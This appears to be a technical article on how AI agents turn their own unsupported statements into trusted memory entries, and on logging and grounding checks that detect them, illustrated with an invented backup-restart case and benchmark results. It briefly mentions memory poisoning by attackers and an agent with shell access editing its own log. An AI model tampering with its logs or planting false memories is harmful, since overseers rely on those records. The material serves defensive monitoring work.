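# Detecting self-reinforcing fabrications in AI agent memory by monitoring recall of unconfirmed entries

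## How a made-up entry becomes a standing belief

A self-reinforcing fabrication is an error in an AI agent's memory that begins when the agent stores a statement its language model made up. The agent later reads the statement back, uses it and restates it until it looks better supported than it is. An AI agent here is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database client and reading the results. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and in most agents its parameters don't change between tasks. The agent therefore has to keep anything it needs for later tasks outside the model, in a store called persistent memory. A single record in that store is a memory entry.

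Such a memory can keep an agent from repeating its mistakes. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that has no memory, so on Monday it retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A memory would have preserved that lesson, but it would preserve a false one equally well.

### Write, recall and action

An agent with a memory goes round a cycle. A write adds or changes a memory entry. A recall loads an entry into the model's context. The model then produces an action, which may be a tool call, a reply to a user or another write. Du puts the cycle into two equations:

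aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the policy π (in practice, the language model) produces an action a from the current input x, the goals g and whatever the function R reads from the memory M. The function U then computes the next state of the memory from the old state, the input, the action, the environment's feedback o and any reward r. Because the action is an output of the first equation and an input to the second, text that the model generated normally goes into the memory it will read later. U receives the action and the feedback as separate arguments, but M does not have to keep them separate afterwards. Du concludes that one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps.

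Products write to memory in different ways. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes an agent that checks a directory of memory files before each task and edits those files as it works. The system adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to record "status / progress / thoughts etc" there, so the files can hold the model's own thoughts alongside statuses that may come from tool output. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* documentation describes a service in which a language model extracts facts from a session's history and merges them with older entries. That history contains the agent's own responses as well as the user's messages and the agent's tool actions. The merging is a form of consolidation, in which a memory system rewrites conversations or older entries into shorter stored facts.

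Generated text can therefore enter memory in several ways. The agent can write down its own guess. An extractor can take a sentence from one of the agent's earlier answers, where it looks much like any other sentence in the transcript. A consolidation step can produce a statement that was in neither the conversation nor the older entries. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, scores extraction, updating and question answering separately, because a test of final answers alone cannot locate the operation that introduced the error. Its evaluation of several systems found persistent weaknesses in accuracy and updating, so it is unsafe to assume that the writing step only copies what it is given.

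### Fabrication, provenance and confirmation

A fabrication is a memory entry whose content the model generated without support from anything the agent observed. A guess that happens to be right is still a fabrication, but an entry the agent copied correctly from a log is not, even if it has since become false. This definition suits monitoring because a program can often check whether an entry has a source even when it can't check whether the entry is true.

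An entry's provenance is the recorded link back to the observation, document, tool result or person it came from. Confirming an entry means checking it against evidence that does not derive from that entry. For example, an agent can confirm an entry about when a backup ends by opening the backup job's log, but not by reading a second entry that it wrote based on the first. An unconfirmed entry is one that has had no confirmation since the agent wrote or last changed it. Most entries in most stores are presumably unconfirmed, including many that are correct.

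Researchers usually call made-up output of a language model a hallucination. Any harm from a hallucination in a single answer is limited to that answer and what the reader does with it. *Honest Lying* (2026), a preprint on agents that write notes about their own failed attempts, distinguishes this single-generation error from false content that an agent stores, retrieves, acts on and reinforces. Storage also changes who can object. The user who received the original answer might have known that it was wrong, but the person affected three weeks later sees a scheduled job or a finished report and may never see the sentence it is based on.

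The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) calls the later half of this process memorization hallucination, which it defines as an agent's tacit trust that its memory is "accurate and reliable". The agent does not check what it has stored, so its decisions may rest on entries that are outdated, made up or mixed together from several others. The survey divides memorization hallucination into retrieval hallucinations, where the agent retrieves irrelevant or non-existent information, and update hallucinations, where it wrongly modifies or deletes entries. One cause it lists is inaccurate writing, such as when a summary is too general, omits a crucial detail or distorts its source.

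Their definition is broader than fabrication in that it also covers an agent that relies on a once-correct entry after the facts have changed. It also places the fault more in using an entry unchecked than in writing it. Both writes and recalls need monitoring. A fabrication that the agent never recalls only takes up space, and an agent that checked every entry before relying on it would catch most fabrications at the first recall.

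### An invented example: the backup that ends at 02:00

In this hypothetical case, an operations agent looks after a company's servers. At the end of a routine maintenance task, it writes a note for its future self that includes the sentence "the nightly backup ends at 02:00". The agent opened no job log during the task, and no file or message it read gave an end time. The model produced a time because the note had a place for one, and 02:00 is a plausible time for a backup to end.

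| Step | What the agent does | Entries giving 02:00 | Observations of the end time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the note (entry 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Recalls entry 1 in three tasks | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Writes a summary of recent work that repeats the time (entry 2) | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Recalls entry 1 in two more tasks | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Writes another summary that repeats the time (entry 3) | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | Recalls entry 1 in a sixth task, along with both summaries, and schedules a database restart for 02:15 | 3 | 0 |

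No step in the table looks wrong on its own. The agent is supposed to consult its notes before a task, summaries should repeat operational details, and fifteen minutes is a reasonable margin after a backup. But if the backup actually runs past 02:15, the restart interrupts it.

By the sixth task the model's context holds three entries, of different dates and in different wording, that agree on the time. A person who found three such notes in a filing cabinet would probably trust them. The last column of the table is the reason not to, and the odds form of Bayes' theorem makes it exact. The odds that a claim is true, after a piece of evidence, equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio: the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A line in the job log has a high ratio, because the backup program records 02:00 when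 the job ends at 02:00 and some other time when it does not. Entry 1 has a ratio of about 1. The agent had read nothing that depended on the real end time, so it would have written 02:00 in either case. (The ratio may be slightly higher than 1, since a model that has absorbed a great deal of text about servers may guess better than chance.)

For entry 2 the probabilities are conditional on entry 1, which was in the context when the agent wrote the summary. Writing H for the claim that the backup ends at 02:00, E₁ for entry 1 and E₂ for entry 2:

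P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, not H) = 1

The summary repeats the time because the note contains it, and it does so equally often whatever the backup does. The same is true of entry 3 and each of the six recalls. If an agent had instead taken the time from three sources with independent errors, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, together they would multiply the odds by 125 and raise a claim from even odds to above 99 per cent. Anyone who treats the three backup entries as three such sources reaches the same 99 per cent without any observation to support it.

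Agreement between entries is evidence only to the extent that the entries come from separate observations. If the agent had opened the job log while writing the second summary, entry 3 would have had its own source and would count as evidence. A store that keeps only text does not record how many separate observations its entries come from.

Recalling an entry can keep it in memory, even though recall adds no evidence that the entry is true. Du describes MemoryBank, a chatbot memory modelled on human forgetting curves, which reinforces entries that the system often accesses and lets neglected ones fade. Anthropic advises developers to periodically delete memory files that haven't been accessed for a long time. Both are sensible ways to keep a store small, but under either of them a fabrication that the agent recalls in six tasks outlasts a well-sourced fact that it never needed.

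Recall can also stop the agent from checking whether an entry is true. Du describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a programming interface always returns errors with a certain parameter. The agent then avoids that call, so it never collects the evidence that would overturn the conclusion. Similarly, the backup agent already has an end time in its context, so it has no reason to open the job log, the only place where the error would show.

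Recent experiments provide some support for the restating in steps 3 and 5. The preprint *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes the reuse of a stored error from error reproduction. In error reproduction, a faulty rule shapes how the agent carries out a task, the record of that task is used in the next round of summarising, and the new summary contains the old error. This can happen even when the summarising step never receives the original rule. In the backup case, the record of a restart at 02:15 might be enough to produce a later summary stating that the backup is over by then. Deleting entry 1 would leave both summaries and that record in place.

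Wang and colleagues also compared agents that stored the guidance they had generated for a task with agents that discarded it afterwards. Discarding it gave the higher success rate on held-out tasks in all four settings. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the gap was 28.0 percentage points with Llama-4-Scout (54.7 against 26.7 per cent) but only 3.3 points with Qwen3-Coder-Next (96.0 against 92.7). These figures measure task success, and an agent can fail for many reasons besides a false rule in its memory. The researchers claim only that the links they found between earlier and later rules are consistent with the feedback loop. *KEEPER* (2026), another preprint, looks more closely at individual false claims, tracing them through repeated rewrites of a memory text. It uses the term "self-consistency bias" for the survival of claims that were already wrong before a rewrite.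 A rewrite can even strengthen such a claim, because consolidation may turn a hedged remark into a confident, free-standing fact, as *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports.

### Cases outside the laboratory

*Sonnet hallucinated. My agent stored it as fact*, by the developer חן, describes the whole sequence in a home-built agent. When the agent was asked about "Claude Mythos", its local model timed out, so the agent passed the question to Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. Sonnet replied that Mythos was folklore and not an actual model. This was wrong, as Anthropic had announced the model in April 2026. The agent's summarising layer then wrote five rows to its database. Four were categorised as "fact", and three of those were differently worded claims that Mythos did not exist. The source column of every row contained only the word "summary".

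One wrong answer had produced three agreeing entries before the agent recalled any of them. Four days later, חן asked the same question in a fresh session, and the agent repeated the false claim, now supported by its own stored entries. When the developer challenged the answer, the agent listed those entries. The design included a checking step, but it depended on the local model, which was down, so the entries were stored unchecked.

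A reader of the post asked whether Mythos existed, and pointed out that if it did not, the agent's memory had been right and its owner wrong. The developer answered with links to Anthropic's announcement. The five rows alone could not have settled the question. The account is self-reported and concerns one system. The post prints the rows, but the only evidence for the conversations around them is the developer's description.

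Chen had at first taken the agent offline, believing that someone had broken into it. The suspicion was reasonable, since an attacker can also plant false entries, for instance through a web page that the agent reads and summarises into its memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) catalogues many such attacks. The entries discussed here are those that an agent makes up itself.

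Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) contains a second case without an attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing an early Pokémon game in which a thirsty guard blocks the way. In later remakes, the player has to bring this guard an item called TEA, which does not exist in the original. The model nevertheless adopted the goal of finding the TEA at several points and spent many hours searching for it. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for the worst episodes, in which misinformation about the game got into the goals and summary that the agent carried forward, and could take a very long time to undo. This case involves a false statement within one very long task, whereas the backup example runs across several. It still shows where a convincing fabrication can come from, because the TEA exists in the remakes and a model that has learned about both versions can easily mix them up.

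*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) is a field report from a two-person calligraphy business that runs about a dozen AI roles. Each role loaded a state file at the start of a session and updated it at the end. In the session when the business emptied one of these files, the role still confidently gave a wrong answer three times by repeating an old line from it, and each time only checking the source of record corrected the error. The line was out of date but, as far as the report shows, not invented, and the business ran no controlled experiment.

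## What the logs must record

Entry 1 in the backup example differs from a sentence copied out of a job log only in its history. That history covers what the agent had read when it wrote the entry, how often the entry came back into the context, and whether anyone compared it with the backup job. The agent's runtime has to log this history. The runtime is the ordinary program around the model that assembles the context, carries out tool calls and writes to memory.

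The log must contain enough information to detect three warning signals: a write with no source, repeated recall of an unconfirmed entry, and an action whose trigger value has no known origin. A trigger value is the number, name, date or identifier that causes an agent to act or is used as an argument of the action, such as the time of the restart.

### Four kinds of event

| Event | Fields to log |
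|---|---|
| Write | Entry id and version, text, writer, time, source type, evidence ids, parent entries |
| Recall | Entry id and version, task, time, whether the agent used the entry or only loaded it |
| Confirmation | Entry id and version, claim under test, evidence consulted, result, time |
| Action | Tool, task, time, and the value and origin of each argument |

The writer is the agent, extractor, consolidation job or person that produced the entry. The source type is user statement, tool result, retrieved document or model generation. Evidence ids point to observations elsewhere in the log, and parent entries are the older entries the new one was derived from. The version number matters because a confirmation covers only the text that someone checked.

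In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of evidence tracing in agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend logging similar fields for each memory write, plus the operation that produced the entry (a copy, a summary or a merge) and a confidence value. Logging the operation takes almost no extra work. A confidence value generated by the model is only an estimate of whether its own sentence is true, so it can't replace a source.

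The runtime can record exactly which entries it recalled, provided it also logs those it adds to the prompt automatically at the start of a session. Whether the agent used an entry is harder to establish but worth recording, because, as *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, an unsupported claim propagates only through reuse. The survey by Wang and colleagues treats dependence on an entry as something an evaluator can only infer, for example by replaying a step without the entry and checking whether the output changes. In the backup example, even a replay could mislead. If the evaluator removes entry 1 but leaves both summaries in the context, the agent still reads 02:00 and schedules the restart for 02:15, so entry 1 appears to have had no influence. The evaluator has to remove all three entries together.

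A confirmation record needs to be able to show that a check was inconclusive. Yu and colleagues distinguish supported, unsupported and unknown claims, and do not count unknown as favourable. If the agent tries to open the job log and gets a permission error, the result is unknown and the entry stays unconfirmed. The record should also identify the evidence, since whether a confirmation is valid depends on where the evidence came from.

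With these fields, the log of the backup example might read as follows.

| Step | Event | Source type | Evidence | Parents, use or origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write entry 1 | Model generation | None | No parents |
| 2 | Recall entry 1 in tasks 1 to 3 | – | – | Used in task 3, to write entry 2 |
| 3 | Write entry 2 | Model generation | None | Parent: entry 1 |
| 4 | Recall entry 1 in tasks 4 and 5 | – | – | Used in task 5, to write entry 3 |
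| 5 | Write entry 3 | Model generation | None | Parent: entry 1 |
| 6 | Recall entries 1, 2 and 3 in task 6 | – | – | Used to schedule the restart |
| 6 | Action: restart at 02:15 | – | – | Time from entries 1 to 3, plus 15 minutes |

All three signals are now visible. Entry 1 has no evidence, the agent recalled it six times without a confirmation record, and the restart time does not trace back to anything anyone observed.

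### Why the runtime sets the source type

If the model made up 02:00 because the note had a place for an end time, it may well make up "backup job log" because the record has a place for a source. Wang and colleagues call a link that the agent reports about itself "declared" and rank it as the weakest kind. They also class the model's stated reasoning as declared, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on an entry it never mentions. A link that the runtime emits is "instrumented", and anyone can reproduce it from the log.

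The safest default is to record an entry's source type as model generation. The runtime should assign another type only if it copied the text itself or if the write call cites an event that the runtime can find in the log. It can verify that the cited event happened before the write and was in the model's context. But the event's id doesn't show whether the event supports the entry, and a citation may cover only part of what the entry claims, which is a problem for the checks at write time.

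Two kinds of tool result need special treatment. The first is output from another model, which is where the home-built agent got the false claim it stored about Claude Mythos. If the runtime had logged that reply as a tool result, the false rows would have appeared to have a reliable source, so the logs should record a second model's output as model generation, whatever channel it arrives through. The second is a result that repeats what the agent sent to the tool. For example, a scheduler will probably return something like "restart set for 02:15" to the backup agent, which is good evidence about the restart but not about the backup. Unless the runtime links the returned value to the argument it came from, a later summary can cite the scheduler as its source, and the fabrication will look like an observation.

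### Inheritance through summaries and merges

An entry derived from an unconfirmed entry is also unconfirmed until someone confirms either of the two. Without this rule, an agent could remove an entry's unconfirmed status just by rewriting it, because the rewritten entry would have a new id, a recent date and no history of recalls.

Parent links also let a monitor count the observations behind an entry. Let D(e) be the set of observations the agent drew on directly for entry e, and P(e) the set of its parents. The full set of observations behind e is then

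O(e) = D(e) ∪ ⋃ O(p), taken over all p in P(e)

Entry 1 has neither observations nor parents, so O is empty. O is also empty for entries 2 and 3, which add no observations and inherit none from entry 1. Because the formula takes a union rather than a sum, two summaries of one log line count as one observation, which keeps sound entries from looking better supported than they are. Recording these links makes it possible to distinguish three agreeing entries from three independent sources.

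The formula depends on accurate links, and consolidation tends to destroy them. A summarising step reduces a whole session to a paragraph, usually without recording which input led to which sentence. The runtime can list everything in the context as a possible source, but if the context held forty tool results, even a made-up sentence has forty possible sources. Wang and colleagues call these "candidate" links because they show a possible contribution rather than established support. If the runtime lists no sources, the chain ends at the summary.

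When a memory system merges two entries and deletes the originals, the new entry's parents no longer exist, so the log must keep the old versions. A merge can also join a sourced claim to an unsourced one. Flagging the merged entry then raises a false alarm about the sourced claim, while passing it misses any fabrication in the unsourced one. Storing one claim per entry avoids this problem but creates more entries.

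The chain can also run through an action, as in the error reproduction that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe. A summary of the 02:15 restart should therefore list the action record as a parent, which links the summary to entries 1 to 3. Systems built to track how information flows through an agent still have difficulty with summarisation, paraphrase and consolidation, according to the survey of evidence tracing.

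### Provenance and truth

A complete chain shows where a record came from, but the record can still be wrong. The agent might have read 02:00 in a real job log that used a different time zone from the scheduler, or in last month's log, before someone moved the backup. A user might also have misremembered the time. All of these entries would pass a test for a missing source, yet any of them could cause the restart to happen during the backup. A reviewer still has to examine the evidence that the chain identifies.

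The log can also be wrong or altered. Wang and colleagues examined descriptions of observability and provenance systems and found no mention of signing or other protection against later changes. An agent with command-line access might be able to edit its own log, so the runtime should send the log somewhere the agent cannot write.

### What existing memory systems provide

The same survey covers 71 works, 17 of them preprints, and rates named memory systems on five capabilities. In the table below, "full" means an explicit, documented mechanism, and "partial" means an indirect one or one that covers only some types of memory. "Exposed" means the system makes the information available but does not use it.

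| System | What it keeps | Writing | Retrieval | Conflicts | Staleness | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | Observations and reflections | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Reflexion | Feedback on failed attempts | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| MemoryBank | Long-term interactions | Partial | Full | Exposed | Exposed | Absent |
| MemGPT | Text in several memory tiers | Full | Full | Exposed | Exposed | Absent |
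| LongMem | Long-term memory for a language model | Partial | Full | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Mem0 | Extracted and consolidated facts | Full | Full | Exposed | Partial | Partial |
| A-MEM | Linked notes | Full | Full | Exposed | Partial | Absent |

None of the seven fully supports handling conflicts, detecting stale entries or verifying an entry against evidence. The survey rates some security tools that monitor an agent from outside higher than these. It lists Fides and NeuroTaint, which track the flow of untrusted information, as fully supporting conflict handling and verification, and Agent-Sentry, which traces the sources of tool arguments, as fully supporting verification. But these tools recover only how the current run uses an entry, without the entry's history, and their results do not persist beyond the session. A self-reinforcing fabrication builds up over many sessions, so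 they would miss much of the information needed to monitor for it.

The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, without an independent second coder, and the collection of works is not exhaustive. Still, the ratings suggest that a builder should expect to add most of the schema. There is also no ready-made test for the result, since neither of the two memory benchmarks in the survey's catalogue, LoCoMo and MemoryArena, evaluates whether an entry can be traced to its source.

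### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the records software emits about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Its conventions fix the names of operations and fields so that different tools can read the same data. The conventions for generative AI now include memory operations, but they are not final. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, labels them "Development" and had made no official release by 21 August. The registry page in the old location, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, lists operations for tool calls and retrieval but none for memory, so anyone who checks only that page may conclude that the conventions don't cover memory.

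Latitude's *Memory*, the documentation of a monitoring product that accepts these spans, lists seven operations. Four change records: `create_memory`, `update_memory`, `upsert_memory` (create or update) and `delete_memory`. A `search_memory` span records a read, and the remaining two create and delete whole stores. The fields identify the store and the record, give the number of records and the search query, and can include the content itself. A span can therefore record the entry id, the text and the time of an event, and a search span can also show which entries the agent retrieved.

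The list has no field for source type, evidence, parent entries or confirmation. Similarly, OpenTelemetry defines a field for the arguments of a tool call but none for where each argument came from. A builder can add the missing fields as custom attributes. The existing fields for evaluation results, which hold a name, a score, a label and an explanation, can record part of a confirmation, but the entry version and the evidence id would still be custom.

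Recall counts also depend on how an integration maps a memory library's calls to the standard operations. A February draft connecting Mem0 to OpenTelemetry (nagkumar91, 2026) maps the call that lists every entry to `search_memory`, so if an administrator's script made that call, a simple monitor would count a recall of the whole store. The runtime should mark which results reach the model's context, because only those are recalls. The draft also names the record field `gen_ai.memory.id`, while Latitude uses `gen_ai.memory.record.id`, so a monitor should record which version of the conventions its data follows.

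### Storage, latency and privacy

Recalls will probably make up most of the log. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 tasks a day and loads 20 entries in each. At 200 bytes per recall record, that is 4 megabytes a day, and copying 2,000 bytes of text into every record would raise it to 44 megabytes. The text belongs in the write record, and a recall record needs only the entry's id and version. More detailed logging would add little. Wang and colleagues advise step-level logging and using the rest of the budget for replay and human annotation, because no amount of token-level logging can show that an entry influenced an action or that evidence supports a claim.

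How long the log keeps evidence matters more than how much it records. If the operator deletes tool results after 30 days but keeps memory entries for a year, most evidence ids will eventually refer to deleted results, and well-sourced entries will start to look like fabrications. The log should keep at least the relevant excerpt of each piece of evidence for as long as any entry relies on it.

Most logging need not slow the agent down, since the runtime can queue the records and store them in the background. But the check on trigger values has to finish before the agent acts. Latitude builds its history of a memory store shortly after a trace completes, which helps an investigator but would be too late to stop a restart within the same trace. Replays add the most work, because testing 20 loaded entries one at a time means running the step 20 more times. It therefore makes sense to reserve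 replays for alerts and consequential actions.

A log with all these fields is also a second copy of whatever users have told the agent. OpenTelemetry warns that tool arguments, tool results and search queries may contain sensitive information. An older edition of its conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires any instrumentation that captures prompts and completions to let operators turn the capture off, partly for privacy. Without this content, a monitor can still count recalls and follow parent links, but it can't compare an entry with its evidence or match a value to an argument. One compromise is to log only ids, versions and links, and leave the text in the memory store under its existing access rules.

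If a user asks the operator to remove a fact, the operator must also delete the summaries that repeat it. The parent links show where those summaries are, so the operator should erase the text from the log but keep the ids and links at least until the summaries are deleted.

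## Checking whether a new memory has a source

A write with no source is the earliest of the three warning signals. An alert at this point comes before the agent has recalled the entry or repeated it in a summary, so there is only one record to deal with.

The test that needs the least computation is a rule that raises an alert when the write record lists model generation as the source type and the evidence field is empty. A more demanding test, the grounding check, determines whether given evidence supports a statement. The monitor can check the entry against the passages it cites or against a wider selection of what the agent had read before the write. The table compares these options on five invented notes by the backup agent, assuming that the grounding check never errs.

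| New entry | What the agent had read | Label rule | Check on cited passages | Check on wider history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The backup ends at 02:00", no citation | Nothing about the backup | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Same text, citing a disk report | Nothing about the backup | No alert | Alert | Alert |
| Same text, citing the start time | A start at 00:10 and, in another file, a duration of 110 minutes | No alert | False alarm | No alert |
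| Same text, no citation | The same start time and duration | False alarm | False alarm | No alert |
| "Restart the database on Sunday", no citation | Nothing that asks for a restart | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |

### Inferences and plans

The label rule needs no model call, so the runtime can apply it to every write, and it would catch all three entries in the original backup example. But agents also generate a lot of legitimate memories. Wang and colleagues list an agent's reflections as one origin of memory writes, alongside user input, documents and tool output. They recommend that an agent's memory distinguish raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised ones.

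An inference is legitimate if it follows from things the agent observed. The runtime can require any entry labelled as an inference to cite its premises, and a grounding check can then test whether the conclusion follows from them. No observation could show that the agent intends to restart the database on Sunday, so the monitor should exempt plans from the source test. However, a plan must never serve as evidence that the planned action took place. The model may mislabel its own text, so neither the inference label nor the plan label should count as confirmation.

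*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a similar store, which separates facts locked to a source from inferred entries that the system may revise. Its comparison with other products suggests that even a correct label may not last. According to the paper, Mem0 loses an entry's provenance when updating it, and Mastra keeps none after its reflection step, while Hindsight preserves a link from each fact to its source. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system.

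A plan can become a false memory when a rewrite drops the fact that it was only intended. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) describe a user named Sharon Brown who aspired to set up a sports academy, but the memory system recorded that she was actively building one. Another user had modified a car's engine and suspension and was only learning about body modifications, but the stored memory listed all three as work in progress. Liu and Zhao also followed memories through repeated extraction and consolidation. When Gemma-4-31B wrote the memories, the share that misstated whether an event was planned, uncertain or real rose from 15.8 per cent at extraction to 78.1 per cent by the fourth round. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it rose from 12.0 to 92.6 per cent. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so these figures show a trend but not its cause. Even so, it seems sensible to store an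 entry's status in a separate field that consolidation has to copy.

### Model statements inside a transcript

A label can also mislead when the source is a whole conversation, because the transcript contains the model's own statements as well as the user's. *HaluMem* tests for this with 20 invented users. The data for each user was built in six stages: a profile, an outline of changes in career, health and tastes, a sequence of events, the memories a system ought to store, the conversations, and questions about them. HaluMem-Medium has about 30,000 turns and 15,000 reference memories. HaluMem-Long adds irrelevant exchanges to the same material until each user's history reaches about a million tokens. Annotators checked 700 sessions of the Medium version and found 95.7 per cent of the content correct.

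The conversations contain 2,648 distractors, false statements about the user that the assistant makes in passing and the user does not confirm. In the paper's example of a mistake reaching the memory, an assistant wrongly recalled that the user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive. The user replied with the right names, Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stored Mark.

After each session, GPT-4o compared a memory system's stored memories against the reference memories. The results on HaluMem-Medium, in per cent, were as follows.

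| System | Reference memories extracted | Extraction accuracy | Distractors ignored | Updates missed | Updates wrong | Wrong share of updates made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.91 | 60.86 | 56.80 | 74.02 | 0.45 | 1.7 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.28 | 61.86 | 55.70 | 75.24 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| Memobase | 14.55 | 32.29 | 80.78 | 94.25 | 0.55 | 9.6 |
| MemOS | 74.07 | 59.55 | 44.94 | 37.48 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
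| Supermemory | 41.53 | 60.83 | 51.77 | 82.47 | 1.15 | 6.6 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 52.31 | 0.42 | 0.9 |

Extraction accuracy averages a correctness score over everything a system extracted. Every system scored below 62 per cent, and scores on HaluMem-Long ranged from 26 to 46 per cent. The test also penalises irrelevant entries, so the remainder is not the share of fabrications. Entries that matched a reference memory scored between 86 and 92 per cent, so the errors were concentrated in the other entries. Zep has no extraction scores because its interface cannot return all the entries from a session.

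The rates of wrong updates are low partly because HaluMem divides by all the updates a system should have made, and most systems missed most of them. The last column, calculated from the two before it, divides by the updates a system did make, which gives Memobase an error rate of almost 10 per cent. Memobase also ignored the most distractors, but it extracted so little overall that this may show only that it rarely writes. MemOS extracted the most reference memories and missed the fewest updates. Several people worked on both HaluMem and MemOS.

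Later systems have improved on some of these scores. *MemReader* (2026), which trains small models to decide what to store, reports extraction accuracy of 91 to 96 per cent on HaluMem-Medium. But its models ignored only 18 to 34 per cent of the distractors, so they stored roughly two thirds or more of the assistant's false statements. The paper marks lower values in this column as better, the reverse of HaluMem's definition, but the measure is probably the same because the paper reproduces HaluMem's figures for the older systems unchanged. Perhaps a more thorough extractor copies the assistant's claims as readily as the user's.

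*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) presents MOSAIC, a system that reached 72.0 per cent accuracy and ignored 69.7 per cent of distractors on HaluMem-Medium. Both figures fell by about half on HaluMem-Long. MOSAIC got 2.85 per cent of the updates on Medium wrong, more than any other system in the table. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) trains its memory writer with a verifier that checks each change to the store. The trained system made 46.84 per cent of updates correctly and missed 48.64 per cent, which leaves about 4.5 per cent wrong if the three rates add up to 100, as they do in HaluMem. These comparisons are all inexact because MOSAIC ran on a newer base model than the systems whose published scores its paper quotes, and MemReader's evaluation used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

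The distractor results matter most for a monitor, because a distractor closely resembles the false claim about Claude Mythos that the home-built agent stored as fact. The runtime should label each turn of a transcript with its own source type, so that a sentence taken from the assistant's turn counts as model-generated.

### Cited passages and the wider history

A grounding check can simply compare words. In *MemTxn*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) accept a write only if the cited passage occurs in the source and contains every word of the new value in the same order. This rule made no mistakes on 60 sound writes and 179 corrupted ones, whereas a gate that relied on a Qwen language model accepted 72 corrupted writes and rejected three sound ones. However, the researchers had corrupted the writes by inserting negations, reordering words and substituting words from outside the source, which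 are the changes the rule is built to catch. The rule would miss a deletion that turned "the backup no longer ends at 02:00" into "the backup ends at 02:00", because the remaining words are still in order. It would also reject a harmless change from "02:00" to "2 a.m.". Cui and colleagues say that it does not establish truth, or who did what to whom. It is best suited to entries that should copy a number or identifier exactly.

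Most entries paraphrase their source, so checking them requires a language model or a person. DerivAudit, a preprint by Liu and Zhao, used models to judge whether stored memories follow from the history before them. It sampled 400 unedited memory writes, half from conversations in the LoCoMo benchmark and half from HaluMem-Medium. The models judged each write against two sets of evidence. The first held only the passages that the writer had cited. The second added up to 12 passages that a keyword search found in the conversation before the write, for at most 16 in total. The models were not told which passages the writer had cited.

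| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Citations insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Of these, supported by the wider history | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| All writes supported by citations | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| All writes supported by the wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

An alert on every write with insufficient citations would therefore have been wrong about three times in five. In most of these cases the agent had read the evidence but failed to cite it. Incomplete citations can also hide an error. In one conversation, Tim said he was learning the violin and, when asked about the piano, said he had played for about four months. The memory system recorded that he had been learning the violin for four months. The cited passages appeared to support this, and only the wider history showed that the four months referred to the piano.

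A builder could run the wider search only when an entry's citations don't support it, which would skip about half of the searches but miss errors like Tim's violin. Either way, the verifier (the model that checks whether the evidence supports an entry) needs to be given the passages together. Of the 201 writes supported by their citations, 39 depended on several passages combined, and a program that scored each passage separately could reject all 39.

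A failed search does not prove that an entry has no source, because the evidence may use different words or lie beyond the limit of 12 passages. When a failed search had reached that limit, Liu and Zhao left the case unresolved, and a monitor should likewise record it as unknown.

The labels behind these figures come mainly from language models. Two model instances judged each write independently, and a third settled disagreements without knowing which had given which answer. Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 96.0 per cent of a stratified sample. However, the study also shows that models tend to accept plausible combinations of facts, so some of the writes labelled as supported may not be.

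### Older entries as evidence

The wider history must not include the agent's older memory entries. Recalled entries appear among the tool results in an agent's log, and a keyword search for the end of the backup would probably rank them first because they share the most words with the new entry. If the monitor accepted them, entry 1 would count as a source for entries 2 and 3. DerivAudit does not count earlier memories as independent evidence for claims drawn from the same history.

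Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, build this exclusion into the memory's structure. They borrow the idea of source monitoring from psychology, where it means telling what one has perceived from what one has imagined or inferred. Their system keeps verbatim passages, S, separate from generated claims, and every claim x must satisfy

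∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

where sup(x) is the set of items that x rests on. The set can't be empty, and it can contain only verbatim passages, so one generated claim can never support another. On BEAM-100K, a benchmark of long conversations, the system scored 37.5 per cent on questions that it should have declined to answer, against 25.0 per cent for the next best. Jin and colleagues measured answers, however, and did not count how many fabrications the constraint kept out. A claim can also satisfy it by pointing to a passage that is irrelevant.

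Some designs instead score a new entry higher if it agrees with older ones. MOSAIC scores each extracted value on whether the user stated it directly, whether it agrees with previously stored values and whether it is specific, and discards values that score below 0.6. This is reasonable for MOSAIC, which extracts values from a user's replies. But in an agent that writes its own notes, entry 2 would score higher for agreeing with entry 1 and for giving an exact time. Asking the model the same question several times, as self-consistency gates do, doesn't help either, because repetition adds no new observation.

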